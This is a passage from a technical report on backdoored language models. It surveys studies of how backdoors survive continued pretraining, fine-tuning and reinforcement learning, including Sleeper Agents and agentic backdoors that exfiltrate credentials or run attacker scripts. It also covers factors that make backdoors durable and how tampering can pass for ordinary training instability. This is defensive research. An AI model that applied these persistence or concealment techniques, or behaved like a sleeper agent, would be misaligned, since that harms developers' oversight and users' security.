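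Later federated attacks lasted longer. *SPA* (2025) reports an ASR above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack ended, in a system with no defense. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), a new attack's ASR stayed high after the malicious participants left at round 400, while Neurotoxin's gradually declined. *STAIN-FL* (2026) found that a backdoor's ASR fell quickly to 40% but could then take hundreds of rounds to fade. One backdoor's ASR never settled below 20% in 919 rounds. Measuring lifespan as the time until ASR drops below 50% would miss this later period, which could still matter to an attacker who can try the trigger many times.

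### Clean training after a pretraining backdoor

The most relevant evidence comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its 143,000 steps. Poisoned text taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps.

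Souly and colleagues varied how often a poisoned batch appeared and how much of each such batch was poisoned. The attack success rate (ASR) declined slowly, at a rate that depended on the mixture of poisoned and clean text. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, the researchers drew no general rule, but their results show that two backdoors with the same initial ASR can differ in how long they last.

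In a second test, they trained the model on five fully poisoned batches at step 142,000 and then on clean text for the remaining 995 steps. The attack success rate fell roughly logarithmically, so it dropped about as much between 10 and 100 clean steps as between 100 and 1,000. The backdoor still worked some of the time at the end. The learning rate was at its lowest by then, which probably slowed the fading.

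Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that only resembled the trigger, but these mistakes soon became rare. A developer might therefore find fewer signs of the attack by testing the model a few hundred steps later than by testing it immediately.

Both tests planted the backdoor through training data, but later honest training would act on a backdoor from an altered update in the same way. The larger problem is that the tests were short. A change halfway through Pythia's training would leave about 72,000 steps, and 1,700 steps is less than 3% of that. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found backdoors that lasted through whole pretraining runs, but they spread poisoned documents throughout the data, so the models kept relearning the behavior.

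### How quickly models forget what they read

Researchers have tracked how well models retain ordinary text over much longer stretches of training. Bordt and colleagues inserted benchmark questions, four times each, into the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. This raised its accuracy on those questions by an average of 17 percentage points. After another 25,000 steps, or about 13% of the remaining training, 87% of the gain had disappeared.

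After training on about 12.5 billion tokens of new text, a model with 124 million parameters forgot even questions that had appeared 144 times in its training data. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, the model never forgot the questions completely. Large pretraining runs mostly use new text, which should help the models forget.

OLMo-7B has 5.9 times as many parameters as OLMo-1B, and the two models' forgetting curves lined up when OLMo-7B had been trained on 5.9 times as many tokens. If a backdoor followed the same pattern, it would last longer in a larger model.

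In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, models always forgot faster than weight decay alone would predict, so the researchers used weight decay to estimate forgetting in runs too expensive to repeat. By this estimate, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of training, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

A backdoor might not fade at the same rate as a benchmark question. Questions use words and facts that appear in much of the later text, while a backdoor may depend on a feature that never appears again. Bordt and colleagues warn that random strings and other unique information may behave differently. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) found that models memorized strings of rare tokens more easily than other inserted strings.

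### Early and late changes

Backdoors planted early in training usually don't last as long. In *BaFFLe* (2020), backdoors planted in an image classifier during rounds 100 and 300 of federated training lost most of their effect within one round, probably because the model was still changing quickly. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) also found that early attacks worked less well, so its researchers waited to attack until the model had nearly finished learning.

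*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern for text. The team pretrained 1-billion-parameter language models and inserted passages, biographies and test questions during different parts of the run. Models trained on this material only in the first quarter had not retained it by the end. Those trained on it only in the last quarter retained more than a model trained on it throughout. In Bordt and colleagues' small models, questions spread evenly through training had the strongest effect, but those inserted early again had the weakest.

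The learning rate complicates this pattern. It usually falls during training, so text seen late changes the weights less, but the updates that follow are also smaller. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) shows the second effect clearly in an image model, which was much slower to forget examples it had seen just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, separated the two effects. They repeated the last 23,852 steps of OLMo 2 1B's training, during which the learning rate falls steadily to zero, and replaced some of the text with new documents. The original run served as an unaltered twin. The researchers measured how much one reading of a document raised the average log-probability of its tokens, in nats:

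| When the model read the document | Peak effect | Share left at the end | Effect left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | About 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | About 0.018 |

Early documents started with four times the effect and lost four times as much of it, so anyone who tested only the finished model would conclude that timing didn't matter. Across all documents, 68% of the peak effect remained after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The real shares are probably lower, because Banaei and colleagues measured the peak about 500 steps late on average.

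The same cancellation could occur when someone alters gradients in ordinary data-parallel training. AdamW multiplies the altered gradient by the current learning rate, so an alteration made late in training would have a smaller initial effect but last better.

With DiLoCo, an attacker adds the delta to the pseudo-gradient after the local steps, so a low inner learning rate shrinks the honest updates that would later wear the delta away, but not the delta itself. If a delta faded like these documents, a late one would keep about four times as much of its strength as an early one of the same size. A DiLoCo run is therefore probably most vulnerable late in training, when the learning rate is low and the model has most of the abilities that a backdoor would redirect.

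The last few rounds are less favorable to an attacker. Outer momentum spreads the effect of an altered update over many rounds, so training might end before most of that effect reached the weights. If the clipping threshold had fallen along with the size of the honest updates, it would also tightly limit the size of an altered one.

Developers should still protect the earlier rounds. An attacker who keeps access to the link could plant the backdoor again whenever it faded, and only the honest training after the last alteration would then weaken it. A developer who discovers old tampering can't assume that later training has removed the backdoor, so going back to a checkpoint from before the tampering would be safer.

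### From federated rounds to pretraining steps

Neurotoxin's backdoor kept an ASR above 50% on Reddit for 67 rounds, but federated rounds are hard to convert into pretraining steps. A DiLoCo round contains 500 local steps, so 67 of them would be 33,500 steps, whereas a federated round may involve only a short burst of training on a few devices. Even if the rounds were equivalent, a backdoor planted halfway through a million-step run would have to last about 1,000 more DiLoCo rounds, roughly 15 times as many as Neurotoxin's did.

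Extending the published curves also leaves the question open. Judging from Banaei and colleagues' figures, the effect of a document halved about every 4,400 steps at first and every 8,700 steps later. At either rate, almost none of the effect would remain after 500,000 steps. But the halving time was still growing when their run ended, and a backdoor that depends on weights that honest training rarely changes could fade more slowly.

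A direct test would start from a pretraining run with published checkpoints, optimizer states and data order. Researchers could plant a harmless backdoor, such as a change of language, by altering one update early, halfway or late in the run. They would then continue normal training to the end and compare each model with the unaltered original. For Pythia, the halfway test would take about 72,000 steps. Measuring the ASR after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 72,000 steps would show whether the slow decline that Souly and colleagues saw continues or reaches zero. Repeating the test with both AdamW and DiLoCo's outer optimizer would show whether late changes last longer when the learning rate doesn't shrink them.

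## Does an implant survive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

A backdoor that lasts until the end of pretraining could well survive post-training too, although published results range from complete removal to no weakening. Post-training turns a model that only continues text into an assistant or an agent. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good responses. They often follow it with preference training, which teaches the model which of two responses is better, and reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for doing tasks well. In experiments so far, SFT has weakened many backdoors, but RL has usually made little difference.

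### Sleeper Agents and its replications

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes two of these backdoors. One made a model write secure code when the prompt gave one year and insecure code when it gave the following year. The other made the model repeat a hostile phrase whenever a fixed marker appeared in the prompt.

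Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on safe responses, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behavior, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalizes the misbehavior. None of these reliably worked. The models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the trigger present as without it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it no longer misbehaved on prompts that only resembled the trigger. A developer testing with such prompts might wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

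Larger models kept their backdoors better through RL. However, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out that Hubinger and colleagues did not vary model size in their SFT experiments.

That replication rebuilt the hostile-phrase backdoor in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, starting from an ASR of 100%. The replicators then tried two kinds of SFT without the trigger, one on ordinary helpful answers and the other on answers written in the style of a pirate.

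| Model | How the backdoor went in | Did ordinary SFT stop it? | Did pirate SFT stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| 70B | Not distilled, Adam | No | Yes |
| 70B | Distilled, SOAP | No | Yes |
| 8B | Distilled, Adam | No | Mostly |
| 8B | Not distilled, Adam | No | No |

SOAP is an optimizer, like Adam. "Distilled" models learned from answers that a model wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the reasoning deleted. Distillation made backdoors more durable in *Sleeper Agents* but less durable here. The distilled data in *Sleeper Agents* may have repeated the hostile phrase more often, which could explain the difference.

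Even the successes in the last column were incomplete. When the replicators trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned. In some ordinary SFT runs, the backdoor disappeared early and came back as training continued. A single clean test after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor is gone.

The learning rate also strongly affected how many steps were needed. On the 70B models, pirate SFT stopped the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. The high rates damaged the models' other abilities, however, so developers can't simply raise the learning rate until a backdoor disappears.

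The replicators also tested three backdoored models built by others, and ordinary SFT removed all three backdoors with little damage. They concluded that durable backdoors are harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* might suggest.

### A backdoor in software agents

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tracked a backdoor through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They used three Qwen models as agents that fix software bugs. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the backdoored agent would upload a file of credentials to the attacker.

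The researchers then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might. SFT lasted 3,000 updates and used 5,000 records of successful bug fixes. RL lasted 150 steps, used 1,600 other tasks, and gave full reward for fixing a bug and partial reward for getting close. The SFT data shared no tasks with the data that planted or tested the backdoor.

To make each backdoor last longer, Zhan and colleagues also refined it before the developer's training began. The original backdoors all started with an attack success rate of 100%.

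| Model | Original, after SFT | Original, after RL | Refined, after SFT | Refined, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 triggered prompts, so changes of one or two points are not meaningful. When the trigger always came at the first possible place in a session, RL raised the ASR of the original 30B backdoor from 6% to 12% and of the refined 7B backdoor from 34% to 42%. Chance could explain both increases. A rise from 51% to 70% in an earlier version of the experiment is harder to explain by chance, but Zhan and colleagues did not repeat it on the stricter data.

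The 30B result is the least realistic. Planting the backdoor reduced the share of benchmark tasks the model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, and later training did not restore it. A developer would probably have rejected that model before checking for backdoors.

More SFT lowered ASR mainly when the data was new. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records lowered the 7B model's ASR only from 20% to 17%. A further 3,100 updates on 4,871 new records, starting from near that point, lowered it to 2%. The new records were of failed attempts, so novelty may not be the only reason for the difference. Training on failures might also make the agent worse, but Zhan and colleagues did not measure this.

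### What one step of fine-tuning does to a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues explain erosion by looking at a single step of ordinary training. They measure a backdoor with its own loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the attacker's response when the trigger is present. After one step of plain gradient descent:

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − learning rate × (g_b · g)

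Here g is the gradient of the loss on the developer's data, and g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss. Their dot product, g_b · g, is positive when moving the weights in a similar direction would lower both losses, so honest training strengthens the backdoor. When the product is negative, honest training weakens the backdoor.

Suppose the backdoor loss is 0.2, which means the attacker's response has a probability of 82%. The learning rate is 0.1 and g_b is (1, −2). The effect of one step depends on the developer's gradient:

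| Developer's gradient | Dot product | New backdoor loss | Probability of the attacker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 1) | −5 | 0.7 | 50% |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 0.2 | 82% |
| (3, 1) | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

The formula suggests that two properties help a backdoor survive. One is strength, meaning a low backdoor loss at the start, so that honest training has to raise the loss further to remove the backdoor. The other is gradient compatibility, which Zhan and colleagues define as the dot product divided by the length of g_b.

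To test this, they made many versions of one backdoored model that differed mainly in one property. When compatibility was close to zero, the weakest backdoors kept an attack success rate of 23% after supervised fine-tuning, and the strongest kept up to 95%. Greater compatibility also generally helped backdoors survive, but less consistently. They could not fully separate strength from compatibility, and these tests used the earlier data, in which some tasks overlapped.

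Attack success rate (ASR) is a poor measure of a backdoor's strength because it cannot rise above 100%. The original backdoor in the 7B model had already reached 100%, yet the refined version had a backdoor loss about 30 times lower. Refinement also changed compatibility from negative to positive in all three models. A developer who finds two backdoors with the same ASR therefore can't assume they will fade equally fast.

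The formula is less reliable over thousands of steps, because both gradients change as the model learns. AdamW also rescales the developer's gradient, which can change the sign of the product. Still, the formula probably explains why repeating the same records had so little effect. Once a model fits its training data well, the gradient on that data is small, so each step changes the backdoor less.

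### Why RL changes so little

RL rewards or penalizes only responses that the model produces. If the trigger never appears during training, the model never tries the attacker's action, so RL never directly penalizes it. SFT without the trigger doesn't directly train against the action either, but in the study of software agents it changed the weights much more than RL did. Its learning rate was 100 times RL's highest rate, and it lasted 20 times as many steps. If each step moves a weight by at most about one learning rate, SFT could have moved it at least 2,000 times as far.

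Other studies of agents found a similar pattern. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) report that RL that rewarded an agent for completing its task improved its performance without removing the backdoor. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found that after RL the ASR went from 94.8% to 96.2% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in a 9-billion-parameter one. But in that study the attacker ran the RL, to repair abilities that planting the backdoor had damaged, and did so for only 12 steps on one model and 22 on the other.

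These RL runs are small by commercial standards, and nobody has shown whether a much longer run would eventually remove the backdoors. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2, Cursor's coding model, which received a short round of SFT followed by large-scale RL. If other developers do the same, SFT, the stage that has eroded backdoors most in experiments, may be brief in practice.

### A backdoor learned in pretraining

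In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor during pretraining and tracked it through all of post-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% came from poisoned documents. Clean SFT, direct preference optimization (DPO) and RL then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

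The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. One trigger was a rare string of characters inserted in a note or log attached to an unrelated task. The other was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name in a user's setup request.

Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 tries at each triggered prompt and counted a success if the backdoor worked at least once. They chose this measure because an agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. An appendix gives the average rate for a single try. For the 4B model, the averages over three training runs were:

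| Trigger and measure | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, any of 32 tries | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File path, single try | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, any of 32 tries | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, single try | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The single-try figures are much lower, and they are the ones to compare with most other studies. Successes with the rare string were concentrated in a small share of the prompts. If every try had an independent 2.2% chance of success, about half of the prompts would have produced at least one success in 32 tries, but only 13.1% did. On those prompts, the backdoor worked in about one try in six.

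SFT made this backdoor more active. The pretrained model had not learned the conversation format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. Once SFT taught it that format, the hidden association began to affect its actions. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore miss a backdoor that would work half the time in the finished agent.

How well the backdoor survived depended heavily on how the model had learned it. Some poisoned documents demonstrated the backdoor in invented conversations. Others were ordinary technical documents, such as change logs and forum answers, that stated as a fact which command went with the trigger. After RL, the 4B model's any-of-32 ASR for the file path was 92.7% when it had learned from the stated facts and 3.2% when it had learned from the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later conversations easily overwrite a pattern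 of responding, but that nothing in clean post-training contradicts a false fact.

The large gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret because the requests also differed. The file path came with setup requests, for which running a downloaded script is a plausible response. For the rare string, the researchers deliberately excluded tasks that involved downloading or installing anything. They report testing the rare-string tasks without the trigger, but not the setup requests without the path. Part of the high ASR may therefore come from the type of request. The poison clearly caused the behavior itself, because models trained without it never issued the command.

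Larger models kept the backdoor better in the main experiment. After RL, the any-of-32 ASR for the file path was 13.1% for the 0.6B model, 51.9% for the 1.7B model and 92.7% for the 4B model. Individual runs varied widely, from 24% to 84% for the 1.7B model. Some extra single runs did not follow this pattern. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the 1.7B model reached 20.8% after RL and the 4B model only 0.8%, though the 4B model's corpus was also two and a half times as big.

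Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After RL, the poisoned 4B models chose the right command 67.2% of the time on clean requests, compared with 64.6% for a clean model. At a much lower poisoning rate of 0.0005%, the rare trigger string still worked in at least one try on 1.4% of prompts, but only 0.07% of individual tries succeeded.

### When fine-tuning helps the backdoor

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim of persistence. Its method, P-Trojan, first published in December 2025, chooses a trigger for which learning the backdoor changes the model in similar ways to learning an ordinary task, in this case judging the sentiment of film reviews.

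Researchers fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean film reviews and then on programming and mathematics. They compared P-Trojan with an ordinary trigger made of rare tokens and with BadEdit, which edits the weights directly.

| Backdoor | Model | ASR at the start | After film reviews | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | Qwen 1.5B | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Rare tokens | Llama 1B | 87% | 4% | 2% |
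| BadEdit | Qwen 1.5B | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| BadEdit | Llama 1B | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| P-Trojan | Qwen 1.5B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| P-Trojan | Llama 1B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In a third model, with 0.5 billion parameters, P-Trojan's ASR after both rounds was 99%. But the second round of fine-tuning included some clean film reviews to preserve the model's skill at judging them. Without those reviews, the 1.5B model's ASR fell to 67%. Clean data that a developer includes to preserve a model's skill at a task can therefore also help preserve a backdoor tied to that task.

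P-Trojan did less well in a harder setting. When Zhan and colleagues adapted it to their 7B software agent, 52% of attacks succeeded after SFT, compared with 40% for their original backdoor on the same data. Cui and colleagues tested much smaller models on a narrow task, which may explain their much better results.

Published results are mixed on whether larger models retain backdoors better. They did through RL in *Sleeper Agents* and through all of post-training in Hu and colleagues' main experiment. In the Llama replication, however, backdoors in the 8B models lasted at least as well as those in the 70B models, and Zhan and colleagues' original backdoors lasted best in the middle-sized model. The studies planted their backdoors differently, and a training recipe that suits one model size may produce a weaker backdoor in another. Size alone is therefore a poor basis for predicting whether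 a backdoor would survive in a much larger commercial model.

### What carries over to an altered update

None of these studies planted a backdoor by altering messages between training sites. Later training acts on the weights the same way regardless of what changed them, so the first-order formula still applies. The effect an altered update could have at the start of post-training is much less certain.

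Most of these backdoors were at full strength when post-training began. Zhan and colleagues planted theirs with 1,000 updates to the whole model, and in Hu and colleagues' study, the training documents kept reinforcing the behavior throughout pretraining. A backdoor planted by one altered update might fade during the rest of pretraining, and SFT erases weaker backdoors more easily.

An attacker wouldn't need the developer's exact fine-tuning data. Zhan and colleagues' refined backdoors lasted longer even though the attacker prepared them with tasks different from the developer's. But that attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do and what software would run it, and could experiment on the whole model. Someone on a network link might not be able to run such experiments.

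The BadEdit results may not show that a backdoor persists, although they look like the closest evidence about directly altered weights and the ASR hardly changed during fine-tuning. In BadEdit's original test on film reviews, the attacker's goal was to make the model output a particular sentiment label. If Cui and colleagues used the same goal and counted reviews that already deserved that label, a model with no backdoor would also score about 50%. Ersoy and colleagues' pipeline experiment is better evidence that an added delta can survive safety training, although it began with a finished model.

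Post-training could pose a new risk to a backdoor built from an idle neuron. As in pretraining, honest training has little direct effect on the neuron's own weights while it stays idle. But conversations and computer output differ from most pretraining text, so they might activate the neuron. The backdoor could then cause visible errors, which training would begin to correct.

A backdoor that makes an agent run commands also needs abilities that the model may learn only in post-training. Hu and colleagues' false facts worked because the model could apply them once it had learned to act as an agent. No known experiment has shown that directly editing a pretraining checkpoint can have the same effect.

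A developer who suspects tampering during pretraining should therefore test the model again after SFT and after later stages. The tests should include the kinds of tasks the finished agent will do and the tools it will use, because a backdoor that does nothing in a pretrained model may start to work once the model can act.

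## Can damage pass for ordinary instability?

Sudden damage could easily pass for ordinary instability, because large training runs often break down or behave erratically. Operators usually respond by going back to an earlier checkpoint, which removes recent damage whatever caused it. Slow damage is harder to recognize, because nobody has an untampered copy of a large run to compare with.

### Breakdowns and loss spikes

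Hardware failures are routine in large training runs. *FailBench* (2026) reports that Meta's training of Llama 3 405B stopped more than 400 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty GPUs or GPU memory. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports hardware interruptions several times an hour in a run spread over multiple data centers. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that even if each network link lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would probably fail within half an hour. Many faults also clear without repair. *Leto* (2026) notes that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance. A link that fails and then recovers is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

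Loss spikes are common too. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models, counts a spike whenever the loss rises more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median. In one short spike, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and training continued unaffected. In a longer one, it rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, and the developers resumed from a checkpoint about 2,100 steps before the spike. The table covers five of the models:

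| Model | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7B | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 36B, same batches as the 3.7B | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 7B | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32B, same batches as the 7B | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 375B, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375B, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

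The 7B model had almost five times as many spikes as the 32B model on the same batches, so unusual data can't be the whole explanation. The timing of the spikes doesn't help much either. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that most of an earlier model's spikes came in the first 40% of training. In the newer 32B run, only about half came that early.

Developers can explain some spikes in training loss. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to unusually repetitive text, such as a single token repeated through a whole sequence. In the same run, duplicated samples made the loss dip briefly at regular intervals, 16 times per phase. But *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes jumps from which the loss did not recover and which the researchers could not trace to any particular data. A much lower learning rate prevented these jumps but left the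 model with a higher final loss.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that some tokens had losses above 100 during fast spikes, and that leaving out as little as 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes. A huge loss on a handful of tokens therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone has planted a backdoor.

### Chips that return wrong numbers

Silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong numbers without reporting an error, is the ordinary fault that most resembles tampering. Both can put a wrong gradient into the aggregate while the system appears to work normally. Ma and colleagues report that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini, and that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption.

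These faults can be intermittent. One of the faulty machines that Ma and colleagues tested trained for 450 steps without an error before its weights began to drift. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions, a loss spike near the end left one machine's model with 0% accuracy, compared with 90.8% on a healthy machine. Earlier spikes did little lasting harm. Most faulty machines produced models that disagreed with the healthy machine's model no more often than a model trained with a different random seed did.

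Altenbernd and colleagues caused their faults deliberately and knew when each one occurred, but still concluded that some of the small loss spikes that followed were indistinguishable from normal training.

### Spikes in low-communication training

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes one run that recovered, besides the two that diverged without an attacker. This run also averaged the workers' momentum and had large spikes in training and validation loss. The researchers had not seen this problem in smaller models.

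They also compared two measures of disagreement between workers, one based on their weights and the other on their next-token predictions. In the two runs that diverged, the weights were no further apart than in stable runs, but the predictions disagreed about ten times as much as at the peaks of stable runs. Comparing predictions is therefore a better way to monitor this kind of instability.

If every site received the same altered aggregate, the loss might rise without the sites disagreeing, at least at first. A loss spike without disagreement could then be a useful warning sign, but no known experiment has tested this.

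### Attacks that only do damage

Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, studied untargeted tampering in a pipeline. Their attacker took over a random middle stage in some of the training steps and either reversed the sign of its activations or replaced its gradients with random noise. The researchers fine-tuned several models this way. The table gives the perplexity of two of them (lower is better) when the attacker interfered in 30% or 70% of steps:

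| Model and text | No attack | Activations, 30% | Activations, 70% | Gradients, 30% | Gradients, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, Wikipedia | 29.8 | 24.8 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 2,128 |
| OPT-350M, paper abstracts | 22.6 | 20.9 | 1,384 | 56.1 | 1,384 |
| OPT-350M, web pages | 41.4 | 38.3 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, Wikipedia | 40.1 | 56.4 | 2,504 | 25.5 | 788 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, paper abstracts | 35.3 | 28.9 | 843 | 23.4 | 275 |
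| GPT-2 1.5B, web pages | 53.4 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

Interfering in 70% of steps ruined nearly every model. At 30%, the attacked model did better than the clean one in 7 of 12 cases. Lu and colleagues suspect that the clean models had overfitted, or memorized their training text, because the experiments left out dropout, a common safeguard against overfitting. The results at 30% therefore don't show that lighter tampering is harmless, since a clean run with other problems can be a misleading baseline.

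There was also only one pipeline, so no uncorrupted copy could dilute the corrupted values or serve as a comparison. The proposed defense adds a comparison by having each stage keep a copy of the previous stage's layers, repeat its calculation and check the result against what it received. Each stage also sends its output directly to the stage after next, which makes it harder for an attacker to supply a false input together with a matching false output. When a check fails, a trusted central server narrows down which stages may be at fault, and training can skip the suspicious layers instead of restarting the step.

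When activations were altered in half of the steps, the defense reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on paper abstracts from 818 to 28. The clean model's perplexity was higher, at 59, probably again because of overfitting. The defense takes extra memory and computation because every stage repeats another stage's work. If only the link is at risk, message authentication is enough.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, studied attacks on the direction of the aggregate. As in Zhan and colleagues' formula for backdoors, the sign of a dot product, also called an inner product, determines whether a small step lowers the loss. Here the dot product is between the true gradient and the aggregate, and it is positive when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. Xie and colleagues' attack, inner-product manipulation, tries to make it negative so that the step makes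 the model worse.

Many defenses guarantee only that the aggregate stays within a certain distance of the true gradient. Suppose that distance is 1. If the true gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, the aggregate's direction can be off by at most about 12 degrees. Late in training, the gradient might shrink to (0.3, 0.4). An aggregate of (−0.3, −0.4) would still be within the allowed distance, even though it points in the opposite direction.

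The median can fail this way. In one of the paper's examples, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

Xie and colleagues trained an image classifier with 25 workers and replaced a random selection of the honest gradients at each step. Replacing 12 defeated the median, and replacing 11 defeated Krum. This resembles tampering in transit because the workers stayed honest, but the attacker would need to know the honest gradients and have access to almost half of the links. The geometry is also only a rough guide to language models, because Adam changes the direction of each step.

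### Sudden damage and slow damage

A developer would quickly notice a perplexity in the thousands or a loss that kept rising. In the first phase of the 375B run, 69% of spikes happened on branches that the developers later discarded. Their longest rollback in either phase was 4,217 steps, less than 1% of the run's 450,000 steps. An attacker who repeatedly caused sudden damage would mostly waste the developer's time, which the attacker could also do by blocking the traffic.

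A rollback removes an alteration only if it restores a checkpoint saved before the alteration was made. The 375B run's developers usually began with the latest checkpoint, which was at most 250 steps old, so an alteration made before that checkpoint would remain after the restart. This is a particular problem with DiLoCo, because outer momentum can delay much of the damage by several rounds.

Slow damage, such as the small repeated alterations in "A Little Is Enough" cause, might never trigger a rollback. A detector that compares each loss with a recent median finds sudden jumps, but if the loss stays slightly too high, the median rises too.

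Altenbernd and colleagues measured a similar effect with hardware faults. After a fault in the backward pass, the loss rose for a while and then settled slightly above its old level. Each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average, and over 10,000 steps the faults together set it back by 3,000 to 4,000. Although the faults were much more frequent than in a real run, the researchers could measure the delay only because they had clean runs for comparison. A developer without a clean run would see a model that was learning somewhat slowly.

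A developer also can't always rely on the run's own history. When the 375B model moved to a new data mixture, its average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10, and it was still 0.98 at the end of that phase. The two mixtures differ in difficulty, so these numbers don't show whether the model got better or worse.

Benchmarks provide a separate check, but they can give false alarms. At one checkpoint of the 3.7B model, the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 percentage points, and the score on a mathematics test fell by about 15. The loss did not spike, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint. A decline over several checkpoints is therefore more worrying than a single bad result, which is a reason to test again.

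### Forecasts as a baseline

Without a clean copy of the run, a developer can still forecast what the loss should be. A scaling law is a formula fitted to smaller training runs that predicts the loss of a larger one. A simple version is:

L = E + k × C⁻ᵃ

C is the amount of computing used for training, E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and k and a come from the smaller runs. Suppose E is 1.7, a is 0.15, and a run should end with a loss of 2.0. If tampering wasted 12% of the computing, the loss would end at about 2.006, only 0.3% too high.

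Published error figures for such forecasts on very large runs are hard to find, but repeated training on different hardware gives a rough idea of what to expect. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that when Meta trained tens of models on both AMD and NVIDIA chips, the training losses agreed to within 0.3%. A forecast from smaller models is probably no more precise than that, so it could expose severe damage but miss tampering that wasted about an eighth of the training.

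Developers can also compare the shapes of loss curves. The 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B models in *K2-Horizon* followed almost the same curve once the researchers divided each model's loss by its final value. A run that left this curve halfway through would deserve investigation. But dividing by the final value forces the curves to meet at the end, so the comparison would miss damage that raised the whole curve in proportion. Developers also have to wait until the run ends to make the comparison, unless they use a forecast of the final loss.

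### Finding the cause by replaying

The most useful test is to go back to a checkpoint and repeat the same steps on the same data. The result helps to separate the possible causes:

| Cause | What happens on replay | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable training or unusual data | The spike usually returns | Each machine gets the same results as before |
| Intermittent chip fault | The spike usually disappears | One machine's results differ from its earlier ones |
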